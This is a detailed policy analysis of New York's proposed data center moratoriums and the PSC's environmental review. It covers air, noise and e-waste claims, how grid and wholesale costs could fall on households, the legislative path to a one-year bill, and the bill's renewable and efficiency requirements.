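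The best-known estimate of the harm to health comes from *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The paper assumes that data center generators in Virginia emit a tenth of what their permits allow, and runs those emissions through a federal air pollution model. It estimates that they cause 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms and $220 million to $300 million in health costs a year. These figures are roughly proportional to the assumed emissions, so they would be about half as large if the generators emitted a twentieth of the permitted amount. Virginia's research commission concluded that the generators add little to regional pollution because they rarely run. Both could be right, since even a small increase in pollution can be costly in a region with millions of people.

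New York could accidentally cause data centers to run their diesel generators more. If regulators required data centers to use less grid power at peak times, many would find it easiest to comply by starting their generators, often on hot afternoons when smog is already at its worst. To prevent this, the rule would need to limit diesel use or require batteries.

Gas plants built for data centers are a bigger concern because they run all year. The Sierra Club added up permit filings and other records for 12 large projects across the country and found potential emissions of about 13,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and nearly 6,400 tons of fine particles a year. That averages more than 1,000 tons of nitrogen oxides per project, over ten times the level that makes a facility a major source in most of upstate New York. These are again upper limits, but a plant that runs around the clock will come much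 closer to its limit than an emergency generator will. In a separate report, Earthjustice and the Better Data Center Project expect gas to supply about 80 percent of the power for "bring your own" projects nationally over the next five years. New York's current proposal to make developers secure their own power could therefore worsen local air quality unless it also restricts which fuels they can use.

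### Noise, old equipment and farmland

Data centers make constant noise because their cooling fans and chillers never stop. Virginia's commission found that the low hum isn't loud enough to damage hearing but disturbs some people who live nearby.

In open air, sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A fan that measures 60 decibels at 165 feet would measure about 36 at half a mile, a little below the 40 decibels that the World Health Organization's European office has recommended as a limit outside homes at night. This makes half a mile a reasonable distance for DEC to study. But a large campus is louder and more spread out than a single fan, so its noise could carry farther. If all 316 generators proposed near Massena ran at once, they would be about 25 decibels louder than a single generator at the same distance.

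The bill doesn't specify how to measure the noise. The usual scale, A-weighted decibels, gives little weight to low-pitched sound because human ears are less sensitive to it. A center could meet a limit on that scale while its hum still kept people awake, so DEC should measure low frequencies separately.

The bill's finding that the AI boom will generate "up to 5 million tons of e-waste annually by 2030" is wrong. The figure matches the top of a range in *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), but that range, 1.2 to 5 million metric tons, is a worldwide total for the whole decade from 2020 to 2030. The paper's highest estimate for 2030 alone was about 2.5 million tons. It also found that longer use, repair and recycling could cut the waste by 16 to 86 percent. The bill's estimate that AI hardware lasts two to five years is plausible for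 the most intensively used chips, but the largest cloud companies generally expect their servers to last five or six.

The bill gives no figure for farmland loss. If all 48 data centers in Gonzalez's May count took 300 acres of farmland each, they would use 14,400 acres, about 0.2 percent of New York's 6.5 million acres of farmland. Data centers therefore don't threaten the state's farming as a whole. The loss could still matter to a single town, especially on prime soil, and the bill sensibly asks DEC to study soil types as well as total acreage.

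### The review already under way

DPS's review reached its first formal stage on September 17, when the PSC adopted a draft scope, or list of subjects, for the GEIS that Hochul ordered. The review is part of case 26-E-0045, Energize NY Development, in which the PSC is deciding how large electricity users should connect to the grid and what they should pay. The PSC also issued a "positive declaration," a formal finding that the proposed changes could have significant environmental effects, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026).

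The draft covers water, air, wildlife, farmland, noise, odor, light, public health and the effects on disadvantaged communities. It would treat construction and operation separately and consider alternatives, so some critics have described it unfairly. A form letter on the Natural Resources Defense Council's web page *Protect New York from Data Center Threats* complains that the plan leaves out the environmental effects of building and running data centers. A release for the October 28 rally, published by readMedia, describes a plan that "only looks at the grid's ability to handle data centers".

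Weiser, a legislator in Tompkins County, where Lansing is, makes a better criticism in *Control data center buildout before it controls us*, calling the draft a "laundry list". The draft lists subjects without specifying what data DPS must collect, what methods it must use or how it will decide whether an effect is significant. In several places it provides only that the study "may" cover something, including cumulative effects, which are the combined effects of many projects. These effects are one of the main reasons to do a statewide study, since reviews of individual projects tend to miss them. DPS's approach looks vague next to the three-year bill's instruction to measure noise at intervals out to half a mile.

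The comment period was also short. The PSC first allowed about 30 days, until October 20. Krueger, Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for 120 days and five hearings, according to New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026). Their release ties the request to the one-year bill, but that bill requires the 120 days and five hearings for the draft report and has no scoping stage. SEQRA's rules allow an agency to add important issues after scoping, so the release overstates the problem when it says that the GEIS cannot cover anything missing from the scope. But getting an issue added later is much harder, and most New Yorkers had probably never heard of the comment period. The PSC extended it by two weeks, to November 4.

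That day, 24 groups including Earthjustice and Seneca Lake Guardian sent the PSC a joint letter asking that the study cover the whole industry, with defined roles for DEC and the Department of Health, according to the Earthjustice release on readMedia. They also asked for more detail on how the state would protect other electricity customers, and argued that the state's climate law is binding, whereas the draft treats it as something to consider. The groups suggested that the study evaluate a mandatory state permit for every new or expanding data center, which would close the gap that lets some large projects avoid DEC altogether.

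New York City filed comments too. Earthjustice says the city found "similar inadequacies", but the passage it quotes is milder. In it, the city asks the PSC to clarify parts of the draft so that the study takes a "hard look" at water, reliability, climate, environmental justice and cumulative effects. The phrase comes from the test New York courts apply to challenged environmental reviews, as in *Jackson v. New York State Urban Development Corporation* (1986). If the final study doesn't examine these subjects closely, the city's comments will help anyone who challenges it in court.

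### What "no action" means

SEQRA requires an environmental impact statement to compare a proposal with taking no action. In the PSC's draft, "no action" means that data centers keep arriving under the current rules, without the new connection and cost reforms. The 24 groups want the study to include a scenario in which New York has no new or expanding data centers.

Suppose a group of data centers would use 10 million gallons of water a day under current rules and 6 million under new ones. The new rules save 4 million gallons a day against the PSC's baseline, but the new centers add 6 million against the groups' baseline. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the policy look like an environmental improvement, while the second shows the additional water use the state would be accepting.

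The PSC has a reasonable legal argument. SEQRA's rules define "no action" as what is likely to happen if the agency doesn't adopt its proposal. If the proposal is a set of grid reforms, data centers would probably keep coming without them. But Hochul paused permits so that the state could study data centers themselves, and a baseline that already includes new data centers cannot show their total effect. The PSC could settle this fairly easily by keeping its baseline and adding the groups' scenario as another alternative. That would take some extra modeling, but far less work than redoing the study after a lawsuit.

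The PSC has said its draft already covers water, air quality, public health and community impacts, according to *Who pays for AI?* (2026). That answers the claim that the study is only about the grid, but it doesn't address the baseline or the missing methods. Earthjustice was still raising the baseline and climate-law objections on December 4.

The PSC can now revise the scope before accepting a final version. DPS then has to write the draft GEIS, take comments for at least 30 days and publish the final statement. Under SEQRA's rules, it must then wait at least ten days before issuing the findings that end the pause.

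## Who would pay for the electricity and grid upgrades

Case 26-E-0045, which now includes the environmental study, began in February 2026 as a case about costs. Both bills order the PSC to make data centers cover the costs they cause. Assigning those costs is fairly easy for a new substation, because the utility knows what it spent, but much harder when a data center raises the market price of everyone's electricity.

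### How a data center changes other customers' bills

A data center first needs its own connection, usually a substation and a short high-voltage line. State rules already make new customers pay to install the equipment they need, an approach that the New York Public Service Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026) calls "beneficiary pays". Other customers are therefore fairly well protected from this cost.

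Other customers have less protection from the cost of upgrades farther from a data center. A large center can overload lines and transformers that also serve towns many miles away. The utility strengthens this equipment and recovers the cost, plus a return for its investors, through its rates over several decades. Because other customers also use the stronger lines, people can reasonably disagree about how much the data center should pay.

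Power plants also earn capacity payments for being available when demand peaks. NYISO requires utilities and other retail suppliers to buy enough capacity to cover their customers' highest demand, plus a reserve. If a data center adds to the capacity required and spare plants are scarce, the price rises for all buyers, and a household pays more for the same two or three kilowatts of capacity.

Extra demand can also raise the price of the electricity itself. NYISO accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every plant the price of the most expensive one it needs, apart from local differences caused by crowded transmission lines. If extra demand means running a plant that charges $45 per MWh when one at $43 would have been enough, the price rises by $2 per MWh on all the electricity sold, including what households were already using.

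A data center can also lower other customers' bills by paying its share of the utility's fixed costs. Poles, wires and substations cost about the same whether the utility sells a lot of electricity or a little. The savings are largest where the grid has spare capacity and the data center stays open for decades.

### One data center, three outcomes

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a utility's existing customers use 10 million MWh a year. A developer wants to connect a 200 MW data center, and the utility spends $200 million on shared upgrades, which adds $20 million a year to its costs. Once open, the center would pay $40 million a year in delivery charges. The first two cases differ only in how much the center raises the combined wholesale price of energy and capacity.

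| Yearly effect on existing customers | Plenty of supply | Tight supply | Cancelled after the upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upgrades | +$20 million | +$20 million | +$20 million |
| Delivery charges the center pays | −$40 million | −$40 million | None |
| Rise in the wholesale price | $0.50 per MWh | $5 per MWh | None |
| Extra wholesale cost | +$5 million | +$50 million | None |
| Total | −$15 million | +$30 million | +$20 million |
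| Home that uses 7 MWh | −$10.50 | +$21 | +$14 |

The data center lowers bills as long as it raises the wholesale price by less than $2 per MWh. In the third case, the developer abandons the project and the other customers pay for equipment they don't need. A $200 million guarantee from the developer would have protected them.

Even in the first case, customers of other utilities could be worse off. New York uses roughly 150 million MWh of electricity a year. If the price rose by 50 cents per MWh across the state, those customers would pay about $70 million more and get no benefit from the center's delivery charges. A data center can therefore raise the state's total electricity bill even if it lowers bills for other customers of its own utility.

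### The bill's claims about prices

The three-year bill, as amended in the New York State Senate, states that a Bloomberg analysis found that 70 percent of locations with rising wholesale electricity prices were within 50 miles of "significant data center activity".

This figure means little unless readers also know what share of all locations are that close to a data center. Seven circles, each with a 50-mile radius, have roughly the area of New York State, and data centers cluster around cities, where grids have many of their pricing points. If 70 percent of all pricing points were within 50 miles of a data center, and prices were equally likely to rise whether or not a data center was nearby, then 70 percent of the increases would be near data centers even if the centers had no effect. The sponsors needed to compare how often prices rose near data centers with how often they rose elsewhere.

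The second claim is that household electricity rates rose 13 percent nationally in 2025, "largely driven by the development of data centers". The bill gives no source. According to federal figures, the average residential price rose around 5 percent, from about 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024 to a little over 17 cents in 2025. The 13 percent probably comes from comparing January 2025, at about 16 cents, with September, at about 18. The average price usually rises between winter and early fall, so that comparison exaggerates the trend.

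Data centers also can't explain most of a 13 percent rise, at least through wholesale energy prices. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, modeled which power plants would have run each hour from 2021 to late 2025 with and without data centers. It estimated that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent nationally. By the third quarter of 2025, the effect was about $0.50 to $2 per MWh, depending on how hard the centers were running. A 13 percent increase on 16 cents per kilowatt-hour is about 2 cents, or $20 per MWh. All the country's data centers together accounted for at most a tenth of that, and many had opened before 2025.

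The model leaves out capacity payments and the cost of new power lines, so the full effect on bills could be larger. The estimated increases also vary widely by region. In the region that includes northern Virginia, the middle estimate was an increase of about $5 per MWh, or more than 10 percent. Texas has the second-largest concentration of data centers, but its estimated increase was less than $1 per MWh, which Kay and colleagues attribute to the state building new supply quickly.

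### What happened to retail rates

Studies of what customers actually pay have mostly found small effects. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimated that doubling a state's data center capacity reduced residential electricity prices by 3.5 percent between 2015 and 2024 (95 percent confidence interval: 1.4 to 12.1 percent). The estimated reduction was about half as large for 2019 to 2024 alone.

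Developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, so a simple comparison between states could mislead. The study instead used a 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow highways and data centers tend to follow the cables, so the planned mileage in each state helps predict where companies later built. The method works only if that mileage is connected to electricity prices only through data centers, once the study has accounted for population and economic output. This is hard to check, and states with more highway also tend to be larger and more spread out, which could affect the cost of their grids.

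The result is an even weaker guide to New York because the main estimate comes almost entirely from other states. It compares states within the same region, and the study treats New York as a region by itself. Watten and colleagues also warn that the effect could reverse if equipment shortages make new supply expensive or if utilities build for data centers that never arrive, and both warnings apply to New York.

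A University of Southern California study instead found a small increase in residential prices. Doubling a utility's data center capacity was associated with prices 0.62 percent higher, or less than $1 a month for a typical household, according to *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank. The increase appeared mainly at cooperatives and municipal utilities. The study found no statistically significant effect at investor-owned utilities, which serve most Americans. The brief acknowledges that the association may not be causal.

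The same study found a larger effect on wholesale prices, which rose $3.44 per MWh in the year after a data center opened in the 55 pricing zones it covered, all outside New York. Some of that increase may reflect general price rises that happened around the time data centers opened. The study attributes the increase to the energy part of the price, but most of the markets it covers set a single energy price for all their zones at any one time, so a data center there can't raise that part of the price faster in its own zone than in the others.

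These findings are more compatible than they seem. The Dallas model holds the set of power plants fixed while demand grows, so prices have to rise. Retail studies that cover a decade also reflect new plants and the spreading of fixed costs over more electricity sales. In the illustration's first case, the wholesale price is higher but the total bill is lower.

The industry has overstated the evidence on retail electricity rates. The Data Center Coalition's *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity* (2026) refers to the consulting firm E3's review of more than ten studies. But that review, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), notes that the PJM grid region is an exception to the national pattern.

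### The evidence from PJM

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Virginia. In its capacity auction for the year that began in June 2025, the price for most of the region rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day to $269.92. For a household that needs 2 kilowatts of capacity, that comes to:

$241 × 365 days × 0.002 MW = about $176 a year

Customers whose suppliers had fixed their prices in advance paid less at first, but an increase of this size is noticeable on a bill. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion cost to existing and expected data centers. The retirement of old plants also contributed, as did PJM's decision to credit gas plants with less capacity after many of them failed in a winter storm.

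Planned data centers can raise what customers pay before they open, because PJM buys capacity at auction in advance to meet forecast demand. Customers pay the higher price even if a data center in the forecast opens late or never opens. This undermines NCEA's argument that planned data centers "cannot be blamed for what has already occurred".

Total wholesale costs in PJM rose 56 percent in 2025 to $80.5 billion, according to *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025*, an E&E News article reposted by the campaign group Climate Power. The article says that current and planned data centers led to the increase, and the market monitor called their effects on prices "very large". But the average price of natural gas was also 67 percent higher in the first half of 2025 than in 2024, according to NYISO, and gas plants often set the price of electricity. Data centers probably caused most of the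 increase in capacity costs and a smaller part of the increase in energy costs.

Rutgers Policy Lab (2026), however, found no clear rise in residential bills after a data center opened nearby. It compared bills in 22,834 ZIP code areas across 24 states from 2014 to 2024. This result is consistent with the market monitor's findings because a capacity price applies across a whole region. A data center in Virginia can raise bills in New Jersey as much as bills nearby, and comparing ZIP codes would miss that. The data also end before the June 2025 increase took effect.

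### The evidence from New York

There is much less evidence that data centers have raised bills in New York. Wholesale electricity prices there nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but NYISO (2026) found that they closely followed the price of natural gas, which rose roughly 120 percent at a major delivery point for the Northeast. It also listed large new users among the pressures, along with aging plants, cold weather and supply chain problems. Because fuel costs rose so much, data centers probably caused only a small part of the increase.

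Delivery charges have also gone up. Third Way's *What's Driving Up New York's Electricity Bills* cites rate increases at New York State Electric and Gas and National Grid, which together serve more than 2.6 million upstate customers.

The best-known local estimate is for cryptocurrency mining. In *When cryptomining comes to town*, Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023) found that mining cost upstate households $204 million a year and small businesses $92 million. That averaged $88 a year per household and $168 per small business, according to a summary by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy. Miners use more electricity when bitcoin is valuable, and its price is unrelated to how much power upstate households need. The study used swings in that price to estimate how local customers respond to electricity prices, then calculated what their bills would have been without the miners.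 Local governments collected more business tax, but the study found that it offset only a small part of the higher bills.

Food & Water Watch treats this as proof in its campaign material that more demand raises prices "regardless of who pays for new infrastructure". The group is right that paying for power lines doesn't cancel out a higher market price. But some municipal utilities in the upstate mining towns receive a fixed amount of cheap hydropower from the New York Power Authority. When miners used up that allocation, the utility had to buy more expensive power and charged everyone for it. Most New Yorkers get their electricity from large utilities that don't depend on such an allocation, so applying the $88 to a typical data center would be a mistake.

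The past is also a limited guide because New York's electricity supply is getting tighter. NYISO forecasts a shortage in the 2030s, which makes the illustration's second case more likely than it would have been a decade ago. According to the American Public Power Association, NYISO also expects electric heating and vehicles to add 1,900 MW of demand within ten years. That is slightly more than the 1,700 MW of data centers in NYISO's reliability study.

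A speculative data center in New York's queue has little effect on today's capacity price because NYISO holds its capacity auctions shortly before customers need the power. This gives New York an advantage over PJM, which usually holds its auctions years ahead. But the two grids trade electricity, so data centers in Pennsylvania can raise prices in New York, and no New York law can prevent that.

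### What each measure would make data centers pay

The three-year bill goes furthest in making data centers pay. In a report on rates due within 18 months, the PSC would have to consider whether data centers need their own customer class. Its later orders would have to make data centers pay "all costs" of serving them, explicitly including increases in the prices of wholesale energy, capacity, natural gas and oil.

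This duty would apply to any data center that meets the 20 MW definition, including those already open. Owners of existing centers would presumably object that they had invested under the old rates. The bill also extends the duty to the New York Power Authority, which sells electricity directly to some large businesses, and to the Long Island Power Authority.

The one-year bill in the New York State Senate is more practical. Each utility would have to create a separate rate class for large data centers and charge that class the full cost of serving it. The PSC could not approve any other change to a utility's rates unless the proposal included the new class. New York utilities typically return to the PSC for new rates every few years, so most would have to comply before the final deadline of June 1, 2030.

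A separate rate class for data centers does not completely solve the problem. Utilities usually charge each class for a share of the existing grid as well as for new equipment. The bill requires data centers to cover "the costs incurred" to serve them, which could mean both or only the new equipment. If they paid only for new equipment, they would not help households pay the fixed costs of the existing grid.

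The class may also have very few members. If a utility has two large data centers and one closes, the other could have to pay its share of the upgrade costs. If the utility has only one and it closes, nobody would be left in the class to pay. Guarantees from developers would solve this, but the bill only says DPS "may" require them.

The one-year bill would require the PSC to create an adjustment, updated every year, that makes data centers pay for any increase they cause in "commodity prices." In New York utility billing, "commodity" usually means the supply of electricity as opposed to its delivery. That probably includes capacity, but the three-year bill names capacity prices explicitly. The one-year bill also appears to leave out the two state power authorities, which are largely exempt from the law it amends. It would require a community benefits program on Long Island but not a separate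 rate class there.

Hochul's order guarantees less. It tells DPS to consider a New York Grid Acceleration Fund, which data centers would pay into. According to Davis Polk, the fund could collect advance payments for grid improvements and include an insurance pool for equipment left without a user. The pool would address the illustration's third case, which the three-year bill doesn't mention. The order also required a working group on connecting data centers and dividing the costs, with a report due within 90 days. Kelles points out in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response* that DPS could consider the fund and decide against it, and argues that the one-year bill is stronger because it *requires* a separate rate class.

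The New York Public Service Commission's case could lead to rules sooner than either bill. In its February order, the commission said it may consider long-term contracts, new charges, and requirements that data centers supply their own power or cut their use when the grid is under strain. Its staff must publish a white paper with recommendations by February 12, 2027, according to law firm Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review*. The public could then comment before the commissioners voted, so final rules are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

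| | Three-year bill | One-year bill | Executive order | PSC case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid upgrades | Data centers pay all costs | A separate rate class pays | Possible payments into a fund | "Beneficiary pays", under review |
| Higher market prices | Data centers pay, including for capacity and fuel | Yearly adjustment for "commodity prices" | Working group studies supply costs | Possible charges |
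| Cancelled projects | No specific rule | Optional guarantees | Possible insurance pool | Possible long-term contracts |
| Timing | Report within 18 months, orders after three years or more | All new rates in place by June 1, 2030 | No date for the fund | White paper by February 12, 2027 |

The PSC probably doesn't need a new law to create a data center rate, because in 2018 it let upstate municipal utilities charge cryptocurrency miners and similar customers separately for the extra power they required. But a law would force the PSC to act and make the rate harder for a later commission to remove.

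### Can a utility tariff recover higher market prices?

A utility can easily recover what it spends on a data center through a tariff, its schedule of prices and terms. But when the center's demand raises energy prices, the extra money other customers pay goes mainly to power plants, so the utility does not record it as a cost of serving the center.

These market effects could be the larger part of the problem. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled 371 data centers announced in Texas, with a total demand of 38.9 GW by 2030. In the main case, residential costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. Wholesale prices accounted for 68 percent of the increase, and the other 32 percent came from transmission charges, the part that a conventional tariff could assign to data centers.

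New York's numbers would be different, because the data centers planned in Texas are enormous compared with that state's existing demand and Texas has no capacity market like New York's. But Zhou and colleagues also found that building a quarter of the announced data centers would cause about 60 percent of the wholesale increase, so a smaller amount of construction could still matter. When they left data centers out of the group that shares transmission costs, the total residential increase grew to 1.87 cents. A special rate for data centers should therefore include a fair share of the existing grid's costs.

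The PSC could try to recover the wholesale effect with a surcharge on data centers and a credit for everyone else. Suppose the 1,700 MW in NYISO's reliability study ran constantly and raised the wholesale price by $2 per MWh. Other customers would pay about $300 million more a year, and the data centers would use 14.9 million MWh:

$300 million ÷ 14.9 million MWh = about $20 per MWh

The surcharge is ten times the price increase because the other customers use ten times as much electricity as the data centers. Even a small error in estimating that increase would therefore cost data centers or households a lot of money. The estimate would require a model of what prices would have been without the data centers, and the Dallas model's results for late 2025 differ by a factor of four depending on how much electricity the centers are assumed to have used. New York's utilities could measure that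 use, but regulators would still have to guess which power plants would have closed or opened without the new demand.

They would also have to decide who caused the increase. If a data center and a chip factory open in the same month, both push the price up, but only the data center would pay under either bill. New York's other customers have never had to compensate each other for raising the market price, though even a family that installs a heat pump raises it very slightly. The best argument for treating data centers differently is that a single project can use as much electricity as a city, and households have no practical way to avoid the higher price. But high prices encourage companies to build new power plants, which later bring prices down. A surcharge that ignored this would eventually charge data centers too much, so the one-year bill is right to require an annual update.

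The credit would have to reach customers statewide. A data center near Buffalo could raise the price of electricity in Brooklyn, so crediting only its own utility's customers would leave out most of the people affected. The PSC regulates all the large private utilities and could move money between them, but that would be more complicated than setting an ordinary rate.

The surcharge also carries some legal risk because the federal government regulates wholesale electricity prices. In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland program that effectively replaced the wholesale price a new power plant received. A surcharge on some retail customers that funds a credit for others wouldn't change what any power plant receives, so it looks more like retail rate design, which federal law leaves to the states. The state would probably win, although a developer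 might argue that a charge calculated from wholesale prices comes too close to regulating them.

So a surcharge could recover some of the cost of higher wholesale prices, but only roughly. Preventing the increase is probably easier than measuring it. In the Texas study, building gas plants next to the data centers cut the residential price increase from 1.64 to 0.92 cents, mostly by lowering wholesale prices. Batteries or an agreement to use less power at peak times could also help, with less pollution. The supply has to be new, because a data center that buys the output of an existing nuclear plant leaves other customers to replace that power.

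Synapse Energy Economics' *Making Energy More Affordable in New York* (2026) estimates that households using both electricity and gas could save at least $341 a year by 2030 under a package of policies that requires data centers to bring new clean power. The package also includes other measures, such as expanded incentives for customers' own power, so the $341 isn't an estimate of savings from the data center rule alone.

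### What federal regulators leave to New York

The PSC can't reduce the price a power plant earns in NYISO's auctions, and it generally has to let utilities recover transmission charges approved by FERC, the federal energy regulator. But it can decide how to divide those charges among retail customers, so creating a separate data center class or requiring a guarantee doesn't conflict with FERC's basic role.

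FERC's orders of June 18, 2026, on connecting large users to the grid may change what the state can do. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would impose its own solutions if grid operators didn't address its concerns (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). Five regional operators responded in November by proposing tariff changes (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*).

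The important question for New York is who pays for upgrades when a data center connects directly to the high-voltage grid. If FERC approves a rule that spreads the cost of an upgrade across many utilities, the PSC can't shift the full cost back to the data center's utility, but it could still make the data center pay that utility's share. The PSC's staff may have to finish their February white paper before they know what FERC will allow, so there is good reason to start with what New York clearly controls, such as guarantees and minimum payments.

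## How the three-year bill became a one-year bill and an executive order

Neither house passed the three-year bill. Senator Gonzalez introduced a replacement late on June 1, with three days left in the scheduled session, and both houses approved it on June 4. Governor Hochul left that bill unsigned and ordered a narrower pause six weeks later.

### Five bills become one

In an August newsletter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, Kelles explained that long talks over the late state budget had left legislators about a week for all other policy. To save time, they merged language from five data center bills, including her moratorium, into one.

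New York's constitution normally requires a bill's final text to be on legislators' desks for three days before they vote, so June 1 was almost the last practical day to introduce one. The 12-page bill changes five bodies of state law and shows some signs of haste. For example, the section on efficiency goals in the New York State Senate copy of the Assembly version calls the grid operator "federally designed" instead of "federally designated".

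Gonzalez's partner in the Assembly was Didi Barrett, who chairs its energy committee (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers plan to OK one-year data center moratorium*). Kelles and Krueger, who had led the three-year bill, did not lead this one. But the campaign had a part in the compromise, since Gonzalez, in a statement after the vote published by the New York State Senate, thanked Food & Water Watch for working on the bill.

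Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the bill a compromise with advocates who had wanted three years. He said it was "more of an omnibus bill" and that the two houses had talked to many other stakeholders before settling on it, according to WXXI News.

Gonzalez was more specific in the floor debate, recorded in the New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2026). "We actually wanted initially a three-year moratorium," she said, but the sponsors shortened it in response to opposition and to leave room for economic development. She also argued that a one-year pause would not delay developers much, because a project typically spends two to five years in NYISO's queue anyway.

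That argument also weakens the case for the freeze. If most developers have to wait at least two years for a grid connection, a one-year halt to DEC permits would prevent very little and would mainly affect the few projects nearly ready to build. Mark Masse, who runs Genesee County's development agency, said in early June that the Stream project could have "shovels in the ground in a matter of weeks" if local governments approved it.

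### The votes on June 4

The Assembly voted first and passed the bill 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms. The Senate then passed it, probably by 43 to 17. That count appears in TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* and matches the roll call reproduced on PolicyRisk's legislation-tracking page, *New York A 11560*. Best Law Firms gives the Senate vote as 44 to 16.

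Some Republicans must have voted yes. On the previous bill, which concerned the wording of ballot questions, all 22 Senate Republicans voted no and 38 Democrats voted yes. If the same 60 senators voted on the data center bill, at least five Republicans supported it. The New York Public Interest Research Group, a student-run advocacy organization, also described the support as bipartisan in its statement that day (NYPIRG, 2026).

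The Republicans who spoke in the debate were much less friendly. Bill Weber and Pam Helming questioned the schedule and the details. Mario Mattera, who comes from the building trades, spoke for construction workers, and George Borrello argued that the bill covered up the state's failures on energy.

### What the sponsors gave up and what they gained

The three-year bill relied on a long freeze and on rules that agencies would write during it. Its sponsors gave up most of the freeze. The replacement lasts a year and stops only approvals by the Department of Environmental Conservation.

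In return, they got requirements that take effect without waiting for a study and continue after the freeze ends. The three-year bill directed DEC to require some renewable power without specifying how much, while the one-year bill sets percentages and dates. The one-year bill also adds rules on wages, training and steel, a benefits program for host communities, and separate rate classes for electricity and water.

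Several of these duties apply to data centers that are already open:

| Duty | Minimum size | Existing data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency goals | 1 MW | Yes, with two years to comply |
| Renewable share of electricity | 5 MW | Yes, from 2030 |
| On-site renewable power where feasible | 5 MW | Yes, with no delay |
| Wages, apprenticeships and US steel | 5 MW | Only for expansions |
| Separate rate classes | 20 MW | Yes |
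| Host community program | 20 MW | Only if an expansion adds 20 MW or more |

A company could therefore be exempt from the freeze and still face years of new obligations, which are the part of the bill that matters to most owners of existing centers. The law firm Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature* (2026) also treats the exemptions from the freeze separately from the duties on existing and expanding sites.

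### The renewable electricity requirement

The bill requires any data center with a peak load of 5 MW or more to get at least a third of its power from renewable sources starting in 2030, rising to 90 percent in 2040. The center can generate the renewable power itself or buy it under a contract, and an independent reviewer must check the figures every year.

Take a 100 MW data center that runs at an average of 80 percent of its maximum:

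100 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours = 700,800 MWh a year

A third of that is 233,600 MWh. A solar farm in a good New York location produces about a fifth of what it would if it ran at full output all year, or 1,752 MWh for each megawatt of panels. The center would need this much solar capacity if it used nothing else:

| Period | Renewable share | Electricity per year | Solar capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
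| 2030–2034 | One-third | 233,600 MWh | 133 MW |
| 2035–2039 | Two-thirds | 467,200 MWh | 267 MW |
| 2040 onward | 90 percent | 630,720 MWh | 360 MW |

At about 7 acres per megawatt, 360 MW of solar panels would cover some 2,500 acres, or nearly 4 square miles. Wind farms produce more electricity per megawatt of capacity, and most data centers would probably buy a mixture.

The cost is easier to manage than the land. Assuming, for illustration, that renewable power costs $30 per MWh more than ordinary power, the center would pay an extra $7 million in 2030 and $19 million in 2040. An AI data center of this size costs billions of dollars to build and equip, so finding enough renewable power may be a bigger problem than paying for it.

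The bill doesn't require the supply to be new, so a data center could meet the target by contracting with an existing hydroelectric dam, without adding any clean power to the grid. The reviewer also checks yearly totals, so a data center could buy surplus solar power from summer afternoons to offset gas power it used on winter nights. An hourly requirement would do more for the climate but would be much harder to meet.

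A separate clause requires each center to generate as much renewable power on site as is "technologically, environmentally, and practically feasible", which probably wouldn't be much. A 100 MW center with 100 spare acres could install about 14 MW of solar panels, which would produce 25,000 MWh a year, less than 4 percent of what the center uses. Unlike the renewable shares, this requirement has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law.

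Weber asked why the bill leaves out nuclear power. The state's 2019 climate law calls for a grid with zero emissions by 2040, and reactors can help meet that goal. But the bill borrows a definition of renewable energy that includes sources such as solar, wind and hydroelectric power and excludes nuclear. Gonzalez replied that a data center could get the other two-thirds of its power from any source, including fossil fuels.

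Her answer works for the early 2030s, but by 2040 only a tenth of the power could come from other sources. A data center that paid for a new reactor could not count any of the reactor's output toward the 90 percent. Hochul has told the New York Power Authority to develop new nuclear plants, so the restriction also conflicts with her energy policy. A target for zero-emission power would have avoided the conflict and still excluded gas.

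It isn't clear how the state would enforce the shares. Gonzalez called them "targets" in the debate, although under the bill, every covered center "shall" show that it meets them. The bill sets no penalty for falling short.

### Efficiency goals

Within a year, the state's energy research authority would have to set efficiency goals with the PSC, NYISO and the state Climate Action Council. The goals would have to cover waste heat reuse, and the agencies would have to update them every year. A data center that was open before the bill became law would have two years to comply, and one that opened in the year after that would have one year.

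Gonzalez's press release says the efficiency goals apply to centers above 5 MW, but the bill's text covers centers from 1 MW, as she told the Senate.

The bill doesn't name a measure of efficiency. The usual one is power usage effectiveness, the total electricity a center uses divided by the amount its computing equipment uses. A center with a ratio of 1.5 spends half a unit of power on cooling and other overhead for every unit that reaches the computers. If the 100 MW center improved from 1.5 to 1.2 and did the same computing, its average draw would fall from 80 MW to 64 MW, saving about 140,000 MWh a year. But the owner could use the spare 16 MW to run more computers, and the center would then save no electricity even though its ratio was still 1.2.

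Helming objected that operators who had been in business for years would have to meet goals written later. Gonzalez answered that centers smaller than 1 MW would be exempt, which doesn't help larger ones. The two-year grace period addresses the objection better, but the goals change every year, and the bill doesn't specify whether each update brings a new grace period.

### Benefits for host communities

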